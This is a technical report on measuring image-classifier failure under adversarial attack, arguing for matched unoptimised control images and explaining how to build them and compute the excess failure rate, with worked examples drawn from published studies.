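# Control images for adversarial tests: measuring failure beyond the ordinary error rate

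## Adversarial images, unusual images and ordinary mistakes

An image classifier labels an image with one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers test classifiers in part by building images meant to make them fail, and they usually report the share that the classifier got wrong. These adversarial images tend to be unusual in other ways too, since they may come from an image generator or show a familiar object under stickers or in fog. Classifiers also make many mistakes on unusual images that nobody built to fool them. Researchers can use a well-chosen set of such images, called control images, to estimate how much of the failure rate in an adversarial test would have occurred anyway.

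### What an error rate measures

Given an image x, a classifier computes one score per class and converts the scores into numbers that add up to one. The number for class y, written f(y | x), is the classifier's confidence in y. The prediction, f(x), is the class with the highest confidence. Most of this research uses the ImageNet photograph collection, and a classifier for it has 1,000 classes, including golden retriever and container ship. Because the confidences must add up to one over those classes, the output has no direct way to represent "none of these", and a classifier can assign 99% confidence to a wrong answer.

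A classifier makes a mistake when its prediction differs from the class that people see in the image. If people cannot agree on a class, the image has no correct label and the prediction cannot be scored. The ordinary error rate is the share of mistakes on images from a stated distribution that nobody has optimised against a model.

A model's error rate depends on the distribution from which the test images are drawn. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 broad classes and applied six artificial distortions to them, each at five strengths. One large model, pretrained on images from the web, classified 99.8% of the undistorted photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 88.2% when a checkerboard pattern altered the brightness, 45.2% when small pictures replaced the tiles of the image, and 24.6% when patches of other images covered parts of the object. On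 the same 16 classes, its error rate was therefore 0.2% for undistorted photographs and 75.4% for patched ones. After further training on distorted images, the model reached 67.4% accuracy on the patched ones, so many of them still showed enough of the object to identify it.

Whether an image is unusual also depends on the model's training data. For years the standard test of this kind was ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and similar damage to ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues found that these images are no longer unusual for models trained on web-scale collections, because the web contains many blurred and compressed pictures.

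Generated images are closer to adversarial testing. In *VENOM*, Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025) built adversarial images with Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into pictures. They also tested generated images with no attack. ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, recognised 72% of the pictures generated from class names, but only 40% when they kept ambiguous names such as "drake". Its failure rate without an adversary was therefore 28% to 60%. The 72% is inflated because they had dropped class names that ResNet-50 got wrong. The 40% may count correct answers as failures, since the generator could have drawn the wrong thing from an ambiguous name.

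### Two senses of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers call an image out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on uncertainty in neural networks, notes that some researchers use the term only for images of entirely new classes, while others also include changes of style or context in classes the model was trained on.

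In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) use "covariate shift" to mean a change in the images that doesn't change how they relate to the labels. P(X) differs between training and test, but P(C | X) stays the same, where X is the image and C its class. For example, a painting of a lion still belongs to the class "lion". Because the correct class is one the classifier can choose, one can count how often it gets such images wrong.

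Under semantic shift, the images show classes that are not on the list. *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (2024) defines this as two label sets with no member in common. Any class the model names is then wrong, so the misclassification rate is always 100% and is uninformative. One can still measure whether the model is confident in its wrong answer, but low confidence may be too much to expect of a classifier. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs.

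In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected a dataset for each of the two senses. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 difficult photographs of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as verdigris. They measured accuracy on ImageNet-A, where DenseNet-121, a classifier of the time, scored about 2% and graduate students scored roughly 90%. For ImageNet-O, they measured how well a model's confidence separates these images from ordinary ones.

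An unoptimised control is an image made or chosen without using any model's errors, gradients or scores. Although nobody altered a pixel in either set, ImageNet-A does not qualify, because Hendrycks and colleagues kept only photographs on which ResNet-50 failed. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 pictures, the ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, and after narrowing these down further they picked 80 by hand. A control for misclassification also needs a right answer, so in this report "out-of-distribution image", unless qualified, means an unfamiliar image of a known class.

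### What makes an image adversarial

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give two formal definitions. Let O be the set of images that people can label, o(x) the label people give ("o" for oracle), f(x) the classifier's prediction, and T a set of test images. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are

Aₚ = { x ∈ O : there is an x′ ∈ T with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

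In words, x lies within a small distance ε of a test image x′, people see the same class in both, and the classifier gets x′ right and x wrong. For ImageNet the usual limit lets each colour value move by at most 4/255 of its range, which people rarely notice. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

Aᵤ = { x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

This broader definition doesn't require a nearby test image. It covers any image that people can label and the classifier gets wrong, so it includes every image in the first set.

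Neither definition requires a search, so a badly lit holiday snapshot that the classifier gets wrong belongs to Aᵤ just as much as an image produced by a thousand steps of optimisation. This is a reasonable way to describe what a classifier is vulnerable to, but it doesn't help explain why the classifier failed, because membership in Aᵤ shows only that it made a mistake. To study causes, it is useful to define an adversarial input by its origin, as one produced by a search whose objective is to make a model fail. Under this definition, an input can be adversarial even if it doesn't fool any model.

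The most common search follows gradients. The attacker chooses a loss L, a number that rises as the classifier's confidence in the correct class falls, and computes its derivative with respect to every colour value in the image. The derivative gives the direction in which to nudge each value. The Fast Gradient Sign Method takes a single step,

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

so every value moves up or down by ε. Projected Gradient Descent repeats the step several times and pulls the image back within ε of the original whenever it strays. Each change is tiny, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and since a classifier behaves almost linearly close to x, the small effects add up. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer raises the confidence in that class instead. The same derivatives can steer the input of an image generator, as in the attack of Song and colleagues.

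Other searches need only the classifier's outputs. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) evolve the wording of text prompts and keep those whose generated pictures fool a classifier. One example is "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". A classifier would plausibly struggle with that picture whether or not a search had found the prompt.

### Counting successful attacks

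The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that count as successful. Papers differ on which attempts they include in the denominator. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) includes every attacked scene. *SAIPAS* (2025), which concerns attacks on radar target recognition, includes only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

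An attacker who does nothing still appears to succeed if the success rate includes images that the classifier already gets wrong. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), the classifier was right on 76% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attacker who returned every photograph unchanged would therefore have a success rate of 24% over all 1,000 photographs and 0% over the correctly classified ones. In general, if b is the error rate before the attack and s is the success rate among images classified correctly before it, the rate over all images is b + (1 − b)s.

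*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations, with their accuracy before and during AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The two right-hand columns are calculated from those accuracies.

| Classifier | Correct before attack | Correct under attack | Failures, all images | Failures, images correct before attack |
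|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 57.8% | 40.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 33.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 39.9% | 23.7% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 37.7% | 21.8% |

Changing the denominator changes each classifier's result by 16 or 17 points, even though the attack is the same. *SoundBreak* (2026), on audio attacks, uses the stricter count so that the rate is not "inflated by baseline model errors". *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that a defence may also lower ordinary accuracy, in which case the looser count would include errors caused by the defence as successes for the attack.

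Still, the stricter count excludes only images that the classifier already got wrong before they were altered. It does not show whether a non-adversarial alteration of the same size would have caused the same mistake. It also can't be applied to images generated from scratch, because they have no source image. Jia and colleagues therefore divide the number of misclassified pictures from a prompt by the total number from that prompt, and report rates above 84% for their adversarial set. They do not subtract the classifier's error rate on pictures from the same generator made with prompts that were not found by an adversarial search.

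### Where vision models stand

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best ImageNet accuracy of 91.0% on ordinary photographs. Its 30 ImageNet classifiers trained to resist small perturbations average 73.1% on ordinary images and 46.7% under attack, so this training protects them only partly and lowers their accuracy on ordinary images. When it has full access to the classifier, the attack by Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues succeeds nearly 100% of the time.

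Results on shifted images are more mixed. In the LAION-C experiments of Li and colleagues, the best models matched or beat the best human observers overall, though people still did better on the strongest version of one distortion. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta and found them generally not robust to everyday edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes. The newest general-purpose systems also do worse under shift. In *AdaLoop* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averages 92.6% on familiar versions of 24 visual reasoning tasks and 80.6% out of distribution. These tasks are not image classification, so the figures only suggest that the problem persists.

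A model that improves on one of these tests may not improve on the other. Jia and colleagues found that standard CLIP, a widely used model that links images and text, did better on ImageNet-A than versions trained against perturbations.

Reznik and colleagues found further evidence for this. They searched for generated images on which two robust classifiers gave different answers, and asked people to choose between the two answers. On images aimed at them, each of the four classifiers tested matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials, whereas the majority view of other participants matched on at least 85%. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because one of the two matches on every trial, but none of the four stood out. On images aimed at other classifiers, the same four matched people's choices on 64.6% to 72.0% of trials, still well below the rate for other participants. Being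 the target therefore explains only part of the gap between classifiers and people. The images aimed at other classifiers are not unoptimised controls, however, since they also came from a search against similar models.

### Three failure rates

In an invented example, a classifier fails on 5% of ordinary test images. A research team searches for images that make it fail, and it fails on 52% of the resulting adversarial images. The team then assembles a control set with the same sources, classes and processing as the adversarial images, but without searching for failures. The classifier fails on 38% of the control images.

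Without the control images, the team could not tell why the error rate rose from 5% on the test images to 52% on the adversarial images. The adversarial images came from a search for failures, and they are also a different kind of picture from the test images. These rates could come from a classifier that handles unusual pictures well and fails only under the search, or from one that gets half of all such pictures wrong, whether or not they came from a search. The first classifier needs a defence against attackers, while the second may mostly need more varied training data. Testing more images of either kind would make the two rates more precise but would not identify the cause. The 38% error rate on the controls is direct evidence about the cause, because the controls are the same kind of picture as the adversarial images but did not come from a search.

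## What a control set measures

An adversarial test usually produces two error rates, and a control set adds a third. Let c be the classifier's error rate on ordinary test images, which researchers often call the clean error rate. Let k be its error rate on the matched controls and a its error rate on the adversarial images. In the invented example, c is 5%, k is 38% and a is 52%. Adding and subtracting k splits the gap between the adversarial and clean rates in two:

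a − c = (k − c) + (a − k)

52 − 5 = (38 − 5) + (52 − 38), or 47 = 33 + 14 percentage points.

The classifier makes 33 points of these extra errors because the pictures are unusual, even when nobody is searching for its mistakes. The other 14 points come from optimisation and are the excess failure rate, a − k. In this example, about 70% of the rise in errors would have happened without an adversary.

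The equation is true for any value of k. If the team had set k to the error rate on passport photographs, the two parts would still add up to 47, but they wouldn't mean anything. Whether the 14 points are the effect of optimisation depends on where the controls came from. The figure also applies only to this kind of image. The same search might add 2 points or 60 on ordinary photographs, and the team would have to run it on them to find out.

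### The counterfactual behind the excess

The excess failure rate is an answer to a question about something that didn't happen: how often would these images have failed if the same process had produced them without the adversarial objective? Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give a notation for such questions. Take one starting point, such as a photograph or the random numbers that go into an image generator. Let Y₁ be 1 if the classifier fails on the image that the process makes from it with the adversarial objective, and 0 if it doesn't. Let Y₀ record the same thing for the image that the process makes from it without that objective. Over all starting points, the effect of optimisation is

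P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1).

The adversarial images provide the first term. The second is unknown for those images, so k replaces it. Tian and Pearl call the assumption behind this substitution exogeneity, or no confounding. Here it means that, without the adversarial treatment, the starting points that received it would have been just as likely to fail as those that did not.

Each test needs an exact definition of "without the adversarial objective". The attack by Song and colleagues, for example, adjusts the input of an image generator to minimise a sum of three losses. The first falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer, the second keeps the input close to its random starting point, and the third favours images that a separate classifier still assigns to the intended class. A natural counterfactual is to remove the first loss and run everything else as before.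 With ordinary test images as controls instead, the excess would combine the effects of the search and the generator.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare attack tests on language models to drug trials. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would be invalid, and they find that published attack success rates are often mismatched in the same way. Image tests have an advantage over drug trials because a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but a team can often run a process twice from the same starting point and show both results to the classifier. The control outcome Y₀ is then observed directly. When the process can't be repeated, perhaps because volunteers staged each picture by hand, the controls have to come from other starting points, and the validity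 of the comparison depends on how well those match.

### When the control rate is a fair substitute

The controls must come from the same sources as the adversarial images, with the same mix of classes. Suppose the classifier fails on 60% of the controls that show animals and 16% of those that show vehicles. With equal numbers of each, k is 38%. If the search took 80% of its images from the animal classes, unoptimised images in that mix would fail 51% of the time, and nearly all of the 14 points would be due to the larger share of animals. This can happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts that language models answered 31% to 52% of the time without any attack, depending on the model. In some categories the rate was 80% to 94%, partly because many of the prompts were harmless. An attack tested mainly on those categories would appear to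 have a high success rate even if it had no effect.

When the search itself chooses the classes, matching on class removes part of the search's effect from the excess. If the search settles on animals because they are hard, for example, a control set with the same share of animals leaves out the effect of that choice. The 14 points would then measure only what the search achieves within a class. Either measure can be useful, but the team has to decide which one it wants before it builds the controls.

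Both sets also need the same processing. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) enlarges its generated images from 128 by 128 pixels to 224 by 224 for ResNet-50, which blurs them. If enlarging caused 6 points of error and the controls skipped that step, k would be 32% instead of 38%, and the excess would be 20 points instead of 14. Processing the controls more heavily than the adversarial images would make the excess too small. The number of tries should match too, so if the attacker keeps the best of fifty images, the control procedure should also get fifty tries.

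Labels must be equally valid in both sets. This condition is easy to break, because an attack can make a classifier mislabel a 1 by making the image look less like a 1. Song and colleagues made 1,000 images for each handwritten digit, all misclassified by design, and had five people label each image. In their attack on one classifier, the majority agreed with the intended digit for 96.8% of the intended 8s but only 48.3% of the intended 1s. More than half of the apparent mistakes on 1s were therefore on images that the majority didn't label as 1s.

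In the invented example, suppose every control is valid, but 12 of every 100 adversarial images no longer show their class and the classifier is counted as failing on all 12. The other 88 images include 40 real failures, a rate of 45%, so the excess over the controls falls from 14 points to about 7.

Controls must be chosen without looking at a model's mistakes. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* uses a baseline set generated without optimisation, but keeps only the pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly. That is a reasonable way to pick starting points for an attack, but as a control set these pictures have an error rate of zero by construction, so every failure after the attack would count as excess, whatever caused it.

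*Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) uses the opposite filter. The researchers put black patches on pictures of handwritten digits and kept only those that the network got wrong, so that they could compare its internal scores on different kinds of mistake. This suited their purpose, but if these pictures were used as controls, their failure rate would be 100%. With an adversarial failure rate (*a*) of 52%, the excess would be −48 points, which would wrongly imply that optimisation had made the images easier.

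Filtering on a different model's mistakes causes a milder version of the same problem, because models share many mistakes. For example, DenseNet-121 fails on nearly all of ImageNet-A, even though the filter was ResNet-50.

The adversarial set must similarly include the images from the search that failed to fool the classifier. If the team kept only the images that succeeded, the error rate *a* would be 100% and the excess would be 62 points, however weak the attack.

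### Difference, ratio and share

There are several ways to express the gap between 38% and 52%. The difference, a − k, is 14 points, so the search causes a net 14 additional failures per 100 images. The ratio, a / k, is 1.37. One can also ask what share of the images that the classifier would otherwise have got right were spoiled by the search:

(a − k) / (1 − k) = (52 − 38) / (100 − 38) = 14 / 62 ≈ 23%.

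Tian and Pearl call this the probability of sufficiency. They pair it with the probability of necessity, (a − k) / a, which divides by the failures on adversarial images instead. Here it is 14 / 52, or 27%. On this reading, about a quarter of the failures on the adversarial images occurred because someone optimised the image against a model, and the rest would have occurred anyway.

Both percentages assume that optimisation never turns a failure into a correct answer, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. Suppose that, in every 100 images, the search turned 20 correct answers into failures and 6 failures into correct answers. The net effect would still be 14 more failures, but the search would have caused failures on 20 of the 62 images that would otherwise have been right, or 32%. Without the assumption, their formulas give only a range for this share, from 23% to 84%. At the upper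 end, the search causes failures on 52 of the 62 images that would have been right and corrects all 38 that would have been wrong.

Such an extreme case is hard to imagine when an attacker follows the classifier's own gradients, because each step is meant to lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer. Rescues are more plausible when the attacker optimises against one model and tests on another, or when the search produces a completely new picture. A team that has both versions of each image can count the rescues.

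Dividing by the cases that would otherwise have turned out well is an old idea in medicine. Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, argued in 1958 that when a treatment raises a risk, one should compare the people who escape the harm rather than those who suffer it. In the example, the classifier is right on 48% of adversarial images and 62% of controls. The ratio is 0.77, and one minus that is again 23%.

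Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, show how much the choice of measure can change a predicted risk. A study of a Covid-19 vaccine reported that myocarditis was 3.2 times as common after vaccination. Applying that ratio to a patient whose risk was already 1% gives a predicted risk of 3.2%. Using the share of otherwise unaffected people harmed, which they put at 0.0027%, gives about 1.003% for the same patient.

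The same problem arises when a team predicts an attack's effect on easier or harder images. For each measure in the invented example, the table gives the adversarial failure rate at other control rates if that measure stays constant.

| Control rate | If the difference stays at 14 points | If the ratio stays at 1.37 | If the share stays at 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| 38% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
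| 80% | 94% | 109% (impossible) | 85% |
| 90% | 104% (impossible) | 123% (impossible) | 92% |

A constant ratio can predict a failure rate above 100%. Its predictions also depend on whether one counts the bad outcomes or the good ones, as described in *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022). The share always gives a possible rate, though not necessarily the correct one. Huitfeldt and colleagues show that the share stays constant between groups if monotonicity holds and if whatever makes a case vulnerable to the treatment is equally common in both groups and independent of whatever would have caused the harm anyway.

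For images, that independence is doubtful. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues found that the smaller the amount of random noise needed to make a classifier err on a photograph, the closer the nearest adversarial mistake tends to be (*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, 2019). Images that a classifier is likely to get wrong without an attack may therefore also be easier to attack, in which case the share would be higher in a harder set.

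### The ceiling

A high failure rate on the controls limits how large the excess, a − k, can be. It can't exceed 62 points when k is 38%, or 10 points when k is 90%, even if the search makes the classifier fail on every image. The large model failed on 75.4% of the patched photographs in LAION-C, so no attack could have produced an excess above 24.6 points on them.

Subtracting the control failure rate from the adversarial failure rate can reverse a comparison between two classifiers. Suppose classifier A fails on 10% of controls and 50% of adversarial images, while classifier B fails on 80% and 90%. The excess is 40 points for A and 10 for B, which makes A look far more vulnerable to the adversarial search. But per 100 images, the search spoiled 40 of the 90 that A would have got right, or 44%, and 10 of the 20 that B would have got right, or 50%.

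The share corrects for the ceiling, but it becomes imprecise when k is high because it is estimated from the few images that the classifier would have got right. At k = 100% it is undefined, because the denominator is zero. A team in this position would do better to make both sets of images easier and run the test again. Reporting c, k and a alongside any summary lets readers see how much room the error rate had to rise and calculate the other measures themselves.

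### Does it matter why an image failed?

Song and colleagues define adversarial examples broadly, requiring only that the classifier make a mistake. Under that definition, the control images it gets wrong are adversarial examples too, which makes a control set seem pointless. *Facial Attributes* (2018) uses the phrase "natural adversarial images" for ordinary photographs that a classifier gets wrong but would get right after an imperceptible change.

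*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) sets up a contest with a similarly broad view of attacks. A classifier must label each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers may submit any picture whose label all the human judges agree on, whether they found it by computing gradients or by trying pictures until one worked. A single confident mistake breaks the defence. Brown and colleagues want classifiers that make no confident mistakes, because that would protect people against accidents as well as attacks.

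Some geometric evidence supports treating all mistakes alike. Ford and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the space of possible images, each passing through a photograph, a mistake caused by random noise and a mistake found by a gradient attack. In the slices they highlight, both mistakes lie in one connected region of errors, and the attack's mistake stands out only because it is closer to the photograph. An excess of 14 points is therefore evidence that the search finds errors more often than the same process without the search, but not that those errors come from a separate defect in the classifier.

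A measure of a system's security should count every failure that an attacker could use, whatever its cause. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images and hopes that the model gets one wrong. They also drew a line at a random angle across pictures of handwritten digits and gave the pictures to a classifier with the best defence of its time against small perturbations. This attack required no knowledge of the model, and the median number of tries before a mistake was 6.

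A zero excess therefore doesn't make a system safe. If k and a were both 52%, the search would have added nothing, but the classifier would still fail on about half of such pictures. An attacker could exploit that by taking pictures until one caused a failure. Exposure also depends on how often attackers are present. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended model is preferable to an undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method are present at least 7.1% of the time.

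The total number of failures doesn't show whether optimisation caused them. A researcher who claims that a new search method is good at finding mistakes needs to report the excess of 14 failures per 100 images over the control set, because the other 38 could be found without the method.

The excess can also matter for security. In a separate passage of the paper he co-wrote with Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow argues that the volume of errors is often the wrong thing to measure. An attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, whether they repeat reliably and whether several models share them. The Fast Gradient Sign Method produces one image from each photograph, a tiny fraction of the nearby images, yet most undefended models are very likely to misclassify it. If k were 1% and a were 95%, a classifier would correctly classify almost every unusual picture that reached it by chance, but an attacker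 with access to its gradients could still make it fail nearly every time.

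## How to build a matched control set

The safest way to build a matched control set is to rerun the attack's process with the adversarial objective switched off, and to make as many decisions as possible before anyone sees the classifier's errors.

### Choosing the sources

The team first chooses its sources, which are photographs if the attack alters existing images, or prompts and random seeds if it generates new ones. It draws them by a written rule, such as twenty random photographs from each of fifty classes. It then runs every source through both the attack and the control process, and keeps both results in the data even if the attack fails.

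Researchers who choose sources after trying the attack can easily end up with the ones on which it worked well. Suppose a team tries its attack on some prompts, drops those that gave dull pictures, and then writes new prompts for the controls. The attack and control sets now have different sources, even though the team never looked at a failure rate.

Sources can also contain shortcuts unrelated to the attack. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) asked people to tell cats from dogs in briefly shown pictures. They removed photographs with large green lawns, because nearly all of those showed dogs and people could have answered from the colour alone.

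### Running the process twice

Many attacks minimise a total loss of the form

L = λ · L_adv + L_rest,

where L_adv falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, L_rest covers everything else the attacker wants, such as a realistic picture, and λ sets the weight of the adversarial part. To make the control, the team sets λ to zero and runs everything else as before, with the same seeds, resolution, compression and number of steps.

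Many attacks stop as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, so easy images go through fewer steps than hard ones. Running the attack and its control for the same fixed number of steps avoids this. Using the same seed for both may not be enough, because if the attack draws extra random numbers, its later draws will no longer match the control's. The team can save the starting noise and load it in both runs.

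Saving an image can also erase an adversarial perturbation. In a well-known example, a tiny perturbation makes a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Elsayed and colleagues point out that this perturbation is smaller than one step on the 8-bit scale of a standard PNG file, so it would be lost when the picture was saved. The team should save both sets in the same format and test the classifier on the saved files.

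Images can still be optimised when λ is zero. In the attack by Song and colleagues, the loss term based on a separate classifier would still push each picture towards a clear example of its class, which may make the controls easier than the generator's ordinary output. The team can check by making a second control set with every loss term off. If the classifier failed on 52% of the adversarial images, 38% of the first control set and 45% of the second, the excess would be 14 points over the first set and 7 over the second, and the team would have to say which it was reporting.

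### Labelling and exclusions

People who don't know which images came from the attack then label both the adversarial and the control images. The team mixes the two sets in random order and lets labellers answer "none of these" or "can't tell". No labeller should see both versions of the same source image, because a clear version would give away the answer to an unclear one. Labellers may still guess which images are adversarial if only those have a visible pattern, which is one reason to add a control with such a pattern too.

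Any exclusion rule has to apply to both sets. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, included 8 questions with an obvious answer among the 104 that each participant saw. They discarded the data of anyone who failed one of these, or two in one experiment. This rule is safe because it doesn't depend on how anyone responded to the adversarial images.

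Rules about the images themselves are harder to apply evenly to both sets. If labellers reject an adversarial image because it no longer shows its class, the team should also drop the control made from the same source. In the earlier case, 12 of every 100 adversarial images had lost their class. If the classifier also failed on 9 of the 12 controls from those sources, dropping only the adversarial images would mean comparing 40 failures in 88 with 38 in 100, an excess of about 7 points. Dropping both versions would leave 29 failures in 88 controls, or 33%, and raise the excess to 12.5 points. The larger figure compares two versions of the same 88 sources, though it applies only to sources whose class survives the attack.

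The ban on filtering by a model's mistakes also covers seeing the classifier's answer and then removing a control because it "looks broken". The simplest protection is to finish labelling and excluding images before running the classifier on either set.

### Checking the balance

Even a careful process can produce sets that differ by accident, so the team compares them before calculating the excess.

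The team first compares class counts between the two sets. These should be identical if every source produced one adversarial image and one control. If they differ, the team can reweight the controls by calculating their failure rate within each class and averaging these rates using the class shares of the adversarial set. In the earlier example with too many animals, this would raise the control failure rate k from 38% to 51%.

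The team can next compare the two sets on simple image statistics, such as brightness, contrast, colour and file size. Dividing the difference between the two means by the standard deviation puts every statistic on the same scale. This is more useful than a significance test, which flags trivial differences when there are thousands of images and may miss serious ones when there are only fifty. The team can also check whether a statistic affects the failure rate. If the classifier fails equally often on dark and bright controls, a difference in brightness between the sets will do little harm.

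Frequency spectra can reveal differences in processing that people would not notice. A Fourier transform separates an image into patterns that vary slowly across it, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and patterns that vary quickly, such as fur. The team plots the average strength of each frequency for the control and adversarial sets. Enlarging a small picture leaves it with little fine detail, and JPEG compression also removes some, so a gap at high frequencies may mean that one set missed one of these steps. The gap may also come from the adversarial pattern itself, which often contains fine detail. The team can tell these causes apart by comparing the controls with adversarial runs stopped before the first step of the search.

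Differences in content need another measure. A neural network can turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, so that similar images have similar lists. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, measure how far one image set lies from another by the average distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in the other set. For an adversarial set A and a control set K, this is

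D(A, K) = (1 / |A|) · Σ min d(x, y),

where the sum runs over the images x in A, the minimum over the images y in K, and d is a distance between images or their features. The number means little alone, so the team compares it with the distance between two control sets of the same size made from different sources. It must also leave out each image's own partner, which would nearly always be the nearest neighbour and would make the sets look closer than they are. The features should not come from the target model, because the attack was designed to change how that model represents the image.

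Finally, the team can train a new classifier to tell adversarial images from controls. Both versions of a source must go into the same set, either training or test. An accuracy near 50% on the test sources means this classifier found no difference. Running the same test on two control sets first is a useful check, since accuracy well above 50% there would point to a mistake in the procedure.

### Why the two sets should still differ

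A control set has to differ from the adversarial set. If the images and their classes had exactly the same distribution in both sets, every classifier would fail equally often on both, and the excess would be zero.

More precisely, let q be the accuracy of the best possible classifier at telling the two sets apart, when it knows each image's class and sees equal numbers from both sets. Then

|a − k| ≤ 2q − 1.

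An excess of 14 points therefore requires q to be at least 57%. If the sets were indistinguishable, with q at 50%, the target model would fail equally often on both. A trained classifier may still score 50% when the excess is real if it misses the difference between the sets.

Optimisation can leave traces that simple statistics don't pick up. *NoiseCAM* (Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues, 2023) compares adversarial perturbations with random noise of the same mean, standard deviation and shape. The noise was spread evenly over the image, while the perturbations tended to cluster in patterns. The paper's detector uses maps of which parts of an image influence VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier. In the example shown, it marks the adversarial pattern and gives a blank map for the random noise. Because the detector relies on the attacked model's own gradients, it may be responding to the effect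 that a control set is meant to measure.

If a trained classifier can easily separate the adversarial images from the controls, the team needs to find out which features it relies on. If its accuracy falls from 95% to 60% after both sets are compressed the same way, most of the difference came from file handling, and the team should rebuild the controls. If the classifier still detects the fine pattern that the search added, the controls may be sound. The two sets should match in everything that was settled before the search began, but not in the changes the search made, because those are part of what the team wants to measure.

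### What each control isolates

Switching the objective off is only one way to make a control, and each alternative gives the excess a different meaning.

| Control | How to make it | What the excess over it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched source | Use the source image as it is | The whole attack process, including resizing and compression | Counts damage from processing as an effect of the search |
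| Process with the objective off | Same steps and seeds, adversarial term at zero | The adversarial term, including any visible pattern it adds | For a small perturbation, almost the same as the source |
| Random noise of equal size | Add noise as strong as the perturbation | The arrangement of the pattern, beyond its strength | Lacks the clusters and edges of an optimised pattern |
| Sham-optimised pattern | Flip or move an optimised pattern, or swap it between images | The fit between the pattern and its image | May cover different parts of the object, or keep some of its effect |
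| Pattern optimised against an unrelated model | Same search with another model as target | What is specific to the target model | Often fools the target too, which makes the excess too small |

The last two controls come from a search, so they are optimised and cannot replace k. They help explain the excess over the unoptimised controls. Suppose the invented classifier fails on 41% of images with a sham pattern. Then 3 of the 14 percentage points come from having any optimised pattern on the image, and the other 11 depend on the pattern being in the right place.

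Untouched sources are still worth including because they take no extra work to produce. If the classifier fails on 20% of the sources and 38% of the controls made with the adversarial objective off, processing alone has caused a net 18 additional failures per 100 images.

### Perturbations, patches and generated images

In a small-perturbation attack, the adversarial loss is usually the only term that changes the image, so with it turned off the gradient is zero and the image stays at its starting point. Some attacks start from a random point near the source, so their control is the source plus that random noise. In both cases, the control lacks a pattern as strong as the adversarial one, so the team also needs a random-noise or sham control.

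An attack often changes nearly every colour value by the maximum allowed, up or down by ε, so the perturbation's standard deviation is close to ε. Normally distributed control noise with the same standard deviation would exceed that limit at about a third of its values. The team could instead move each value up or down by ε at random, or shuffle the perturbation's values. Both methods stay within the limit but break up any clusters in the perturbation, while flipping the whole pattern preserves them.

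A patch attack puts a conspicuous pattern on part of the image. A patch can cause mistakes just by hiding the object or drawing attention away from it, so the control needs a patch of the same size in the same place. A plain grey square hides the same area, and an ordinary colourful picture also matches how much the patch stands out. Flipping the attack patch may make a poor control, because attackers often train patches to work from many angles. Cutting the patch into tiles and shuffling them breaks up the pattern more thoroughly, but adds sharp edges between the tiles.

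Some patches also resemble the class they are meant to produce. Elsayed and colleagues reproduce one that makes classifiers output "toaster" and has features that look toaster-like to people. A small photograph of a real toaster would be a useful control. If the photograph produces that label as often as the patch does, the classifier may simply be labeling the second object in the picture.

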